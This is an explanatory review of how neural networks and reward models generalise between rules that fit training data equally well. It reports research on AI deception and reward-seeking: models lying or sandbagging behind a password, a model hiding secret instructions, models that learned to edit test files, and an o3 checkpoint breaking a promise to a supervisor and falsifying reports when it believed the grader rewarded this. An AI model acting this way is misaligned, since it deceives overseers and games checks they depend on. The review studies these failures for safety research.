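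The researchers rejected another popular explanation, that implicit reward models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit models got 99.3% of test pairs right, slightly more than the explicit ones, although they could not write a single correct route.

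In more realistic tests with six language models, neither kind of reward was always better. The table gives average accuracy after training on general chat or on mathematics.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
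| Mathematics | Mathematics from another collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward models did better when the wording changed, as the theory predicts. But the implicit reward models did better when the task changed from chat to mathematics and code, and the researchers do not explain why.

The agreement experiment is evidence against the claim that models never learn the natural rule. Most people shown those answers would infer "prefer agreement", and the explicit reward models behaved as if they had learned it, across four language models and three random seeds each. But a model that had learned a cruder rule, such as "prefer positive words", might have passed the same test. The results from the implicit models show that the success also depended on a design choice with no obvious connection to meaning.

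### What the base model contributes

The explicit reward depends heavily on the language model's existing representations, so reward models built on different language models might keep different preferences after identical training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma models. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. In earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

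The next test used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into *agency*, which concerns individual goals, and *communion*, which concerns relationships. Across 54 versions of the questions, when asked about good things, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words moderately higher and communion words moderately lower than Gemma-based ones did. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. Those from the Llama-based models also included more communion words than agency words, but by a smaller margin, 3.7 to 2.3.

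The same difference appeared in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assigned to these words before reward-model training, and even before instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with other amounts of data, largely removing the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more.

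Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen, however, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000, but that group's training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may also preserve its preferences. Christian and colleagues cite concurrent work by Murthy and others, who found that differences between base models narrowed during training on human feedback but did not disappear.

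This fits the Bayesian account of the bird names, in which the prior determines whatever the data leave open. Adding more preferences narrowed the gap, so they cannot have been entirely neutral between love and freedom. But they contained so little evidence either way that the effect of the starting point was still visible after tens of thousands of examples.

There is no correct answer to what the greatest thing is, and someone who read the same comparisons would have little basis for choosing one. The result therefore shows how much the base model matters, but not that either family generalises unnaturally. One-word answers are also very different from the replies that reward models usually score, although the earlier work found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers.

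This difference was consistent within each family, unlike the differences Eisenstein and colleagues found between random seeds. When Christian and colleagues compared the language models directly, they found it in every pairing of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models they tested, from 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and it generally grew with model size. An ensemble built entirely from one family would probably keep that family's preference, however many members it had.

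## Following the developers' intention or the grader

A reward model that gives long answers higher scores has learned a rule about text. A model trained on those scores could learn the broader rule of doing whatever the grader rewards, whether the grader is a person, a reward model or a program. Following this rule earns at least as much reward in training as doing what the developers intended. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described in 2021 how it could arise in a model that answers questions.

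### Honest answers and expected answers

Christiano imagined training one AI system both to perform a task, such as making money for its owner, and to answer questions about the world. The developers can train its answers only on questions that people can reliably answer. They hope it will then report everything it knows, including things it worked out for the task that nobody else knows.

At least two policies would do well in this training. The *intended policy* is to answer every question honestly, to the best of the system's ability. The *instrumental policy* is to give whichever answer will score best. If the score depends on matching human answers, the instrumental policy is to predict what a person would say.

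Suppose the system bought shares in a company because it inferred from many small clues that the company's executives are discussing a merger. The people who write the training answers know nothing about the talks.

| Question | Intended policy | Instrumental policy |
|---|---|---|
| What profit did the company report last year? | The correct figure | The correct figure |
| Are its executives discussing a merger? | "Probably, yes" | "There is no sign of it" |

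The developers can include the question about profit in the training data, but not the one about the merger, because they don't know its answer. Changing how answers are scored doesn't remove the problem. If raters compare pairs of answers, for example, the instrumental policy is to give the answer they would prefer. This policy gives honest answers when raters can recognise the truth, but is unreliable when a false answer would look just as good to them.

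### Why honesty might be the simpler rule

Christiano had the impression that many optimistic machine-learning researchers expected to find a way to make capable models learn the intended policy. A system that trades on a merger, for example, must already know about the merger, so answering honestly only requires a way to put that knowledge into words. If the same translation works for every subject, a model can learn it from questions people can check and then use it on questions they can't.

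The instrumental policy seems to need an extra step. To predict that an accountant will give the correct profit, a model usually has to work out the profit itself and then decide whether the accountant would know it. An honest model can skip the second step. Some later results also fit the optimistic view. Clymer and colleagues' reward model did well on American history after training only on Python, and OpenAI found that rewarding good behaviour in health conversations improved behaviour on other subjects.

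### Why it might not be

Systematic errors in the training answers can break the tie between the two policies in favour of the instrumental one. Suppose people answer 1,000 training questions and get 990 right, and the ten errors all come from the same popular misconception. An honest model matches 990 of the answers, while an instrumental model, which predicts what people will say, can match all 1,000. Random slips would not have this effect, because neither policy could predict them.

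Even correct answers can give the instrumental policy an advantage. One reader pointed out to Christiano that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the model scores best by choosing the words a person would use. Christiano agreed that developers would need to do something clever to avoid this. He had suggested penalising an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than another, so that harmless differences in wording don't count.

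The instrumental policy may also be easier to learn than it seems. A system that trades shares or talks to customers probably already predicts what people will do. It could reuse that ability to predict its graders, so the extra step in the instrumental policy would require almost no new learning, whereas the system might have to learn from scratch how to express its own knowledge in English. Christiano considered keeping information about people out of the training data, but thought this would be hard in practice.

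Translation could be difficult if the system's concepts differ from ours, and this may lead to a third policy, in which the system first converts what it knows into human concepts and then works out its answer from those alone. Suppose a robot hand is in front of a ball and, from the camera's position, appears to be holding it. A system with this policy might report that the hand is holding the ball, even if it has other information showing a gap between them. It would be wrong on some of the same questions as the instrumental policy, without trying to please its graders.

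Christiano thought a model could learn a simple form of the instrumental policy without making long-term plans or understanding how its training works. It would only need to predict how people will judge each answer and choose the one it predicts they will rate highest. He therefore expected this policy to appear well before *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training to protect some other goal. One reader suggested that a general habit of doing whatever helps with most goals might be just as easy to learn. Christiano disagreed strongly, because learning that habit would take much better reasoning than the language models of the time showed.

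### Testing honesty with French

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano proposed a test that researchers could run on existing models. It uses a language model that has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. Developers who speak no French want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar with a textbook and about definitions with a dictionary, but they can't check its answers about whether a speaker sounds angry or sad.

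| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses this knowledge to predict French text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives answers that sound plausible | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | Not trained |

Once the model is trained, people who speak both languages check its answers about tone. Tone may be a harder subject than grammar, so Christiano suggested a fairer comparison, in which researchers train only one of two models on a subject and then test both on it.

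The middle row of the table is an optional addition. Someone who speaks no French can still reject an answer that translates a word when the question was about the speaker's mood. Training against such answers leaves models that either tell the truth or bluff convincingly. If the model must also be accurate about grammar and definitions, telling the truth about everything might be the easiest rule to learn. Christiano expected the experiment to fail without this addition, and put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

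He wanted only three to five categories, although models usually generalise better from many. In the real problem, developers face a few large jumps, such as from questions people can answer after careful thought to questions they never get right. Developers would learn little about these jumps by training models on a thousand similar categories.

Christiano worried mainly that the test might be too easy. Pretraining text contains many honest explanations of French and few convincing bluffs about it, so a model could succeed by imitating what it has read. The GPT-3 experiments with film reviews had a similar problem, since sentiment was already a familiar task. Christiano suggested later tests with a model that plays Go or StarCraft and must explain the game in English. He also doubted that models like GPT-3 would follow the instrumental policy, so a failure would probably have a more ordinary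 cause.

### Replies to the proposal

One critic put the chance of a negative result above 80%. The critic expected training for plausibility to make answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct, and argued that a coherent but often wrong policy would pass the same checks as a completely honest one, as would policies with any level of accuracy in between. Christiano replied that answering many related questions coherently requires a good understanding of what the words mean to people, and that telling the truth may be the easiest way to stay coherent.

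The same critic was more hopeful about using AI to help people check difficult answers, such as by summarising the arguments on each side. If that works, developers will have fewer questions whose answers nobody can check, and honesty will not have to generalise as far. A failed French experiment would therefore be evidence against relying on generalisation, but not against this approach.

According to another reply, the results might be hard to interpret. Suppose a model trained only to be plausible gives coherent but wrong answers about tone 17% of the time, while a model trained on accurate answers about tone does so 10% of the time. The first model may be failing to report what it knows, or the second may have learned more about tone, including what people mean by the word. Christiano said he would tentatively treat such a result as negative, but would also want to see how the numbers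 changed in larger models.

### What later tests found

Clymer and colleagues' reward models often preferred common human misconceptions to the truth, as expected from Christiano's argument. But the models may have done this because they generally preferred likely text, so the result is only weak evidence that they had learned to predict people.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested more directly how honesty generalises in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They compared ways of making models honest in five settings where the models often lied. They defined a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. None of the techniques could use labelled examples from the test settings, because developers would not have such examples for questions that nobody can check.

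In one setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user hinted at a harmful purpose, but answered the same questions correctly without the hint. In another, the researchers trained a model to obey secret instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny that it had received any. The other settings used a model trained to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password, a model trained to hide its goal, and prompts that gave a model a role with an incentive to lie.

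On average, the models answered honestly 27% of the time. The best fine-tuning method taught them to respond honestly to unrelated prompts that encouraged deception, raising the average to 52%. Adding a carefully written request for honesty to the prompt raised it to 65%. More complicated methods, such as changing the models' internal activity to make them more truthful, did worse than simple fine-tuning and prompting.

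Honesty therefore spread to new situations, but far from completely. Three of the models had been trained to lie or hide what they could do, so the fine-tuning had to overcome that training. This is harder than choosing between rules that fit the data equally well, so the 27% is weak evidence of how often an ordinary model lies. Some of the wrong answers may also have been honest mistakes. When the password model gave a wrong solution, it later admitted the error 77% of the time, but it also reported errors in 40% of its correct solutions.

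The cipher setting most resembles Christiano's merger question. An overseer who can't read the cipher would have no reason to object if the model denied having secret instructions. If the model admits to them anyway, that is better evidence for the intended policy than honesty about a fact the overseer could easily check.

Wang and colleagues also tried to detect lies. Asking a model whether its own earlier statement was true worked fairly well, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking a version of the model that had been through honesty training raised the score to 0.88.

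### From answers to actions

Developers first trained the model with the hidden goal on invented documents describing 52 made-up biases of reward models (its graders), such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, and it began trying to please reward models more generally.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues used similar documents to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. Their July 2026 study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. The researchers call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

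Reward-seeking extends Christiano's instrumental policy from answers to actions of any kind. A model can earn a high reward without being reward-seeking. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model may seek the grader's approval as its goal or to protect some other goal, and the study does not try to separate these two motives.

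Models sometimes reveal a tendency to satisfy the grader in their written reasoning. The researchers asked a partly trained version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, in a prompt that also contained stray text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

Such tests become unreliable when the model recognises them. In a similar test, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote code in the style the user preferred, possibly because it thought siding with the user would score well. A model can also act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through training and left the grader's preferences out of the prompt.

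### How the grader gap works

The researchers started with choices of coding style that make little difference to anyone. In Python, for instance, a *list comprehension* builds a list in a single line, while a *for-loop* adds the items one at a time. The researchers fine-tuned a model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards comprehensions. The documents don't describe how any AI model responds to the grader, so the model can't simply copy a described behaviour.

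If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users must like comprehensions too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. After reading that a fictional European law required comprehensions, it decided that the leadership must want to comply and began using them.

The researchers therefore added an opponent whose preference was the reverse of the grader's. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy on documents in which the preferences are swapped. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they define the *grader gap* as

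grader gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

R is the share of outputs with feature f, which here is the use of comprehensions. G_f means that the grader rewards f, and D_¬f means that the opponent prefers the alternative, which here is the use of loops. The next table gives invented rates for three models.

| Invented model | Comprehensions when the grader rewards them and users prefer loops | Comprehensions when the grader rewards loops and users prefer them | Grader gap |
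|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the grader | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
| Leans towards users | 35% | 75% | −40 points |
| Always writes the same way | 95% | 95% | 0 |

The last model uses comprehensions nearly all the time, but both copies do so equally often, so the habit doesn't affect the gap. A strong habit can still hide a real preference, because a rate near 100% can't rise much further. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore converted each rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting. On this scale, a change from 40% to 70% is an increase of about 1.25, and a change from 80% to 95% is an increase of about 1.56, although the second change is only half as large in percentage points.

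### Does it measure what it should?

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed which of the three each version favoured. On three other sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. Training had moved it towards users on all four sets, but the original model had favoured the grader. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in whom a model favours than at determining exactly whom it favours.

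A more independent check used models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks with a reward for passing the tests, and both learned to cheat by editing the test files. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high reward in a way the developers did not intend. The table gives the average grader gap for comprehensions on short Python tasks, with users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law as opponents.

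| Model | Original version | Version trained to reward-hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than that one behaviour. Redwood had separately observed that gpt-oss-120b learned to reward hack faster and reasoned about rewards more openly than Kimi K2.5, which matches the difference in their gaps. The two other style choices gave similar results on these tasks.

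Each rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy. When the researchers repeated one experiment five times on a smaller model, the final rates differed by up to four percentage points. The five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so the true variation is probably larger. A rise of 53 points is still too large to dismiss as chance, but the increase from 2% to 15% is less certain.

### The gap grows during o3's training

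Højmark and colleagues then tested four *checkpoints*, versions of a model saved at different points in training, from a reinforcement learning run for o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairings of the four parties, and two directions. They compared the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

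On average, the gap between the grader and each of the three opponents rose from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between pairs of opponents, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The grader's gap clearly rose on short Python tasks, but results were mixed elsewhere. For example, the gap between the grader and users probably fell on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

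Better recall might explain part of the rise. The late checkpoint's reasoning mentioned the invented documents' claims more often than the early one's, even when both reasoned for about the same length. If the model recalled the claims about the grader more often, its grader gap would grow even if its preference for the grader never changed. The small changes in the gaps between users and leadership don't rule this explanation out, because those gaps would stay near zero if the model treated the two equally.

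The researchers tested whether recall explained the rise in the grader gap by counting only outputs in which the model correctly recalled at least one party's preference. The average gap still rose against all three opponents. But on each of the ten task sets they had added for o3, the filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs, and on several it left none. When asked directly about the documents, early and late checkpoints answered about equally well. Recall therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole rise, though it may have made the rise look larger.

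Models could prefer the grader partly because they are trying to follow the developers. The grader in the documents belongs to OpenAI, and a model could treat what OpenAI rewards as better evidence of what the company wants than its executives' statements about quotation marks. During the validation work, some models reasoned that OpenAI's grader had a higher priority than users. The next results are harder to explain this way because they involve breaking a promise.

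### Breaking a promise to finish the task

The researchers wrote new documents about conflicts between honesty and finishing a task. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. In the test, the model could finish a coding task only by using a restricted editing tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often the model made the promise and then broke it.

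| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership demands honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership demands finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents in which the grader rewards finishing did not make it noticeably less honest. Nearly all of the gap came from the other copy, which became much more honest after seeing documents in which the grader rewards honesty. The late checkpoint could keep its promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed would score well.

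In one case, the model recalled that OpenAI's leadership considers any broken commitment a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, made the promise and broke it. The researchers selected this example, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

The pattern also appeared in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. However, both tests resemble the situations in the documents, and the researchers tried only one set of documents about honesty. The result is strong evidence of how the late checkpoint behaves in this kind of conflict, but weaker evidence about its honesty in general.

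Højmark and colleagues cite signs of related behaviour in other models. For example, Anthropic found evidence in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned grading. A model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it, so this figure does not measure reward-seeking. The rise during training still comes from one run of one model, on mostly short tasks, and other runs might differ.

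### Was it a tie?

"Do what the developers intend" and "do what the grader rewards" fit the training data equally well only if the grader rewarded the intended behaviour in every training episode. The grader gap measures behaviour after training, so it can't show whether this happened. There is some reason to doubt that it did for o3, because earlier work found that checkpoints from the same run often searched for the grading script and read it. If this ever helped a model earn reward for something the developers didn't want, the data favoured following the grader.

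In Redwood's models, the two rules were not tied, because the training rewarded solutions that passed only after the model had edited the tests. The rise from 33 to 86 points shows that the method can detect the effect of such training, but it is not an example of a model following the grader when both rules would have earned the same reward. The o3 run may lie between a true tie and this case, and the study's results don't show where.

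Following the grader might also be the natural rule to learn from o3's training. A person who saw thousands of coding tasks, each followed by a score from an automatic test, could reasonably infer that the aim was to pass the tests. If so, the late checkpoint generalised as a person might, even though its developers intended something else. But few people would infer from the same tasks that they should lie to a supervisor, unless they had also seen lying rewarded.

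In CoinRun, developers could correct the agent by moving the coin in a few training levels, because the reward stayed with the coin. This remedy doesn't work for a model that follows the grader. When the grader's verdict differs from the developers' intention, the model gets more reward by following the grader, so adding such episodes makes the problem worse. Developers can remove this advantage by correcting the grader's mistakes, but even a perfect grader would reward both rules equally, so its scores alone could never favour the intended one.

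## What decides a tie

The choice between rules that fit equally well depends partly on the learner and partly on properties of the data, such as how varied the examples are. Researchers have isolated several of these influences in settings small enough to measure them.

### What is simple for a network

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured how strongly networks favour some rules before any training. Their networks took seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and returned 0 or 1. A rule of this kind, called a Boolean function, gives an answer for each of the 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

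The researchers gave a network random weights, recorded its 128 answers, and repeated this 100 million times. The *prior* of a rule f, written P(f), is the probability that random weights produce it. To measure the rule's complexity, K(f), they calculated how far a standard compression method could shorten the list of answers. A list of 128 zeros shrinks to almost nothing, while one that looks like coin flips barely shrinks. The prior fell steeply as complexity rose, roughly as

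P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f))

A random network is about a thousand times less likely to produce a particular rule that takes ten more bits to describe than another. But there are also about a thousand times as many rules of that complexity. The two effects nearly cancel, so the network produces simple and complex rules about equally often. By contrast, picking at random from a list of all the rules would almost always give a complex one.

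The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they got every answer right. This left 2⁶⁴ rules, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, that fitted equally well. As in the Bayesian account of the old bird names, the choice between them depends on the prior. But here the researchers had measured the prior, and could use it to predict fairly well how complex the trained networks' rules would be.

A learner that picked among the remaining rules at random would get about half of the other 64 answers right. The networks did better when the true rule was simple, but did poorly when it was very complex. To check that the preference for simple rules was responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. The simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule, but that no longer made up for the huge number of complex ones. The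 networks now tended to learn rules more complex than the true one and made more mistakes when the true rule was simple. Networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs also did worse with a wider range of starting weights.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that many common network designs share this bias. The bias is unlikely to fully explain how large language models generalise, since Mingard and colleagues expect much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 to come from further biases that the optimiser introduces.

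### Why people may disagree about what is simple

A rule that is simple for a person may not be simple for a network. A person can state the *parity* rule, "answer 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1", in a sentence, but it is hard for networks to learn by small improvements. Changing any one input flips the answer, so a version of the rule that ignores even one input does no better than guessing. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work on parity and similar rules in which the simplicity bias of transformers was so strong that researchers could build noisy datasets from which the transformers failed to learn. The maze agents that relied on one colour channel show the opposite mismatch, because their rule was easy for a network but would not occur to most people.

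The claim that networks favour simple rules can also be circular. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any method of prediction favours some rules, and that those rules always count as simple by some measure of complexity. The claim is therefore informative only if researchers fix the measure independently, as Mingard and colleagues did with their compression method. Even then, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes, showing that the bias is a good one takes a separate argument. In the tank fable, for example, a bias towards simplicity would probably favour "sunny" over the intended rule.

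More data can overcome this bias, but only if the rules are not exactly tied. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as an attempt to describe the data in as few bits as possible. The description includes both the rule and whatever the rule leaves unexplained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "sunny" takes 10 bits to describe and "tank" takes 200. If the weather gives the wrong answer for one photograph in 100, recording the exceptions to "sunny" takes about 0.08 bits per photograph.

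| Training photographs | Cost of "sunny", 1% exceptions | Cost of "sunny", no exceptions | Cost of "tank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91 bits | 10 bits | 200 bits |
| 10,000 | 818 bits | 10 bits | 200 bits |

If 1% of the photographs are exceptions to "sunny", "tank" gives the shorter total description after about 2,350 photographs, but if there are no exceptions, "sunny" stays shorter however many photographs the developer collects. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on partly synthetic data moved from simple features to complex ones in the order this account predicts.

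### How easily a model can extract a feature

Which rules are simple for a pretrained model depends on what it already represents. *Extractability* is how easily a model can read a feature from its existing representations. Lovering and others found in 2021 that language models fine-tuned on labelled examples relied more on extractable features, even when those features predicted the labels less well. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this also holds for reinforcement learning.

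GPT-2, a small, early language model, was trained to continue film reviews from their opening words. It earned reward for a positive continuation if the prompt had a target feature, and for a negative one otherwise. In the first tests, every training prompt had both the target feature and a rival feature, or neither, so the two features predicted the reward equally well.

To measure extractability, the researchers trained a classifier to detect each feature using the model. They calculated the *minimum description length* (MDL), the number of bits needed to convey the classifier and the labels. An easily extracted feature has a low MDL. The table gives the rival's MDL divided by the target's, so a figure above 1 means the target was easier to extract. The last column shows the share of training prompts that had to contain only the rival for the model to earn high reward on such prompts in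 testing.

| Target feature | Rival feature | MDL ratio | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | A dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "a" before it | 0.65 | 1% |
| A dash at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |

When the features always appeared together in training, the model scored higher on prompts that separated them if the target feature was relatively easy to extract. Cruz and colleagues describe the correlations as statistically significant but do not give their size. The main experiment used only six pairs of features, and a second, on toxic language, used four.

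The top and bottom rows involve the same two features with their roles reversed. When the features always coincided, the two tasks had the same training data, and the model apparently relied on the dash in both. This earned high reward only when the dash was the target. A person would probably also notice a dash before counting spaces, so the model's failure in the first task may have been natural generalisation.

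The last column shows that harder targets needed more evidence against the rival. But the 50% figure probably overstates how well the model did. At that level, a quarter of the training prompts contained the target, so a model that always wrote negative text would be right 75% of the time. The model seems to have learned to do this, since its reward fell sharply on prompts with both features.

Adding prompts that contain only the rival also leaves a tie between the rules "target" and "target and rival together". They differ on prompts that contain only the target, which training did not include. Among the harder targets, more evidence against the rival clearly helped on such prompts only in the rating task. The same problem arose in image classifiers under partial exposure.

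Researchers can measure extractability before fine-tuning and use it to make a prediction, which is an advantage over explanations supplied afterwards, but they have to know which features to measure. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) applies the idea to models that know a fact in one language but cannot recall it in another. It proposes that if a text's language is easy to recognise and helps predict the answers, language comes to dominate the model's representations, which then separate facts by language.

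*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) gives further evidence that both the data and existing representations matter. It studies classifiers that predict opinions about a restaurant's service from a language model's internal activity. When opinions about food and service were closely correlated in the training reviews, some classifiers relied heavily on opinions about the food. These classifiers were about as accurate as the best of the others, but rewriting only the sentence about food moved their service score most of the way to the opposite verdict. Training on reviews without this correlation removed most of the effect. Some sensitivity to food remained, partly because the language model represented good food and good service similarly.

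### How varied the training data are

Changing the mix of training examples can change which rule a model learns, even if both rules still fit every example. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, worked out when this happens in a simple copying task. Each sequence contains a trigger token followed by an output token. Later the trigger appears again, and the model must predict the same output token. Random tokens fill the gap before the first trigger and the gap before the second. In each training sequence, these two gaps are the same length.

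If both gaps contain three tokens, the output is at position 5 and the second trigger is at position 9. The model can find the answer with either of two rules:

- General rule: copy the token that followed the trigger last time. Researchers call the mechanism that does this an *induction head*.
- Positional shortcut: copy the token halfway along the sequence, which here is at position 5.

If the gaps are instead one and five tokens long, the second trigger is still at position 9 but the output is at position 3. The general rule still works, while the shortcut copies a random token.

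Training on gaps of three strengthens the link from position 9 to position 5, and training on gaps of four strengthens a different link, from position 11 to position 6. Every sequence, however, strengthens the general rule. Mixing many lengths therefore weakens each positional link relative to the general rule. Kawata and colleagues measure this with the *max-sum ratio*:

R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ)

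Here q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with gaps of length ℓ. Longer sequences count for less because the untrained model spreads its attention evenly over more tokens.

| Gap lengths in training, all equally common | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|
| 3 only | 1 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.27 |
| 10 to 15 | 0.20 |

A simplified transformer provably learns the general rule if the ratio is low enough and fails on some new sequences if the ratio is too high. The threshold falls roughly in proportion to the number of different trigger tokens, because the model has to learn the general rule separately for each one. Using somewhat longer sequences meets the threshold more efficiently than using a very wide range that includes very short ones.

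The proof covers a one-layer model whose two sets of weights each get a single large update. The model also receives each token together with the one before it, which makes the general rule easier to learn. A three-layer transformer trained in the usual way also learned the general rule when the data was more varied, but the change was less sudden. Qin and colleagues' grammar learners also needed a variety of centre-embedded sentences to apply the structural rule widely, so the principle probably extends beyond this task.

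*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) suggests that similar shortcuts may explain why small language models miss a pattern that children learn. Children who know several names for objects come to expect that things sharing a new name will also share a shape. Cacioli trained transformers on sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", in which each noun always had the same shape word but varying colour and texture words. The models always picked the right shape over a wrong one for familiar nouns, but scored 50% to 52% on new nouns, where guessing would give 50%. An ideal Bayesian learner recovered the pattern from the same data.

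The score on new nouns is hard to interpret because the models had to choose the shape assigned to a noun that was not in their training data, and no learner could know this unless the prompt also described such an object. Another of Cacioli's tests is more informative. In one set of sentences, some nouns had a fixed texture instead of a fixed shape, and the sentence template also indicated which nouns these were. The models had apparently learned the templates, since they chose the right texture word at least 98% of the time when they saw the template but at most 24% when they saw only the noun.

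### Do these biases favour what people want?

The commercial success of deep learning is good evidence that developers can predict how models behave in familiar conditions, but it is a weak reply to someone who has a specific reason to expect failure in new ones. Some optimists argue that deep learning would have little commercial value if networks did not usually generalise as people want. Critics reply that artillery is useful because gunners have learned to aim, not because shells naturally land on their targets. Developers likewise adjust their data and methods until a model passes their tests, and a model with unwanted goals might pass them too.

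A better argument for optimism is that networks might generalise as people do because networks and brains both learn through many small changes, and they learn about the same world, partly from the same text and pictures. Some apparent differences in bias may be due to differences in data. For example, image classifiers may rely on texture partly because they often train on small random crops of photographs, which can leave out an object's outline. Proponents say that networks trained on larger crops use shape, as people do.

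Critics respond that bears do not share human values, even though a bear's brain is much more like a human brain than a network is. An optimist could answer that bears do not learn from books. But psychopaths have human brains and may have read the same books as everyone else, so a similar way of learning and similar data do not guarantee good values either.

Any system that learns well from real data must favour simple rules in some sense, so people and networks will share much of their bias whatever their values are. That shared bias may not decide which rule a network learns, because "do what the developers intend" and "do what the grader rewards" may both be fairly simple. A person and a network could share almost all their biases and still differ in the few that decide between these two rules.

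Pretraining offers the best answer to this objection. In a December 2025 talk on how human-like AI needs to be, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, contrasted language models with evolved creatures. Natural selection favoured creatures that passed on their genes, but those creatures had no concept of genetic fitness that could become their goal. A language model trained on human writing already has concepts such as goodness and badness, so its later training can draw on them. But the model probably also has the concept of a grader. And having the right concept does not ensure that a model will act on it, since Warstadt and colleagues' language models learned to represent linguistic features long before they preferred to generalise from them.

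Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AI systems will have strange motives, but he argues that imperfect generalisation need not be catastrophic. A model that behaves oddly on some inputs may behave normally on the ones that matter, or its odd behaviour may not be dangerous. For example, an image classifier may mistake a subtly altered photograph of a gorilla for a school bus and still do reasonably well on most new photographs.

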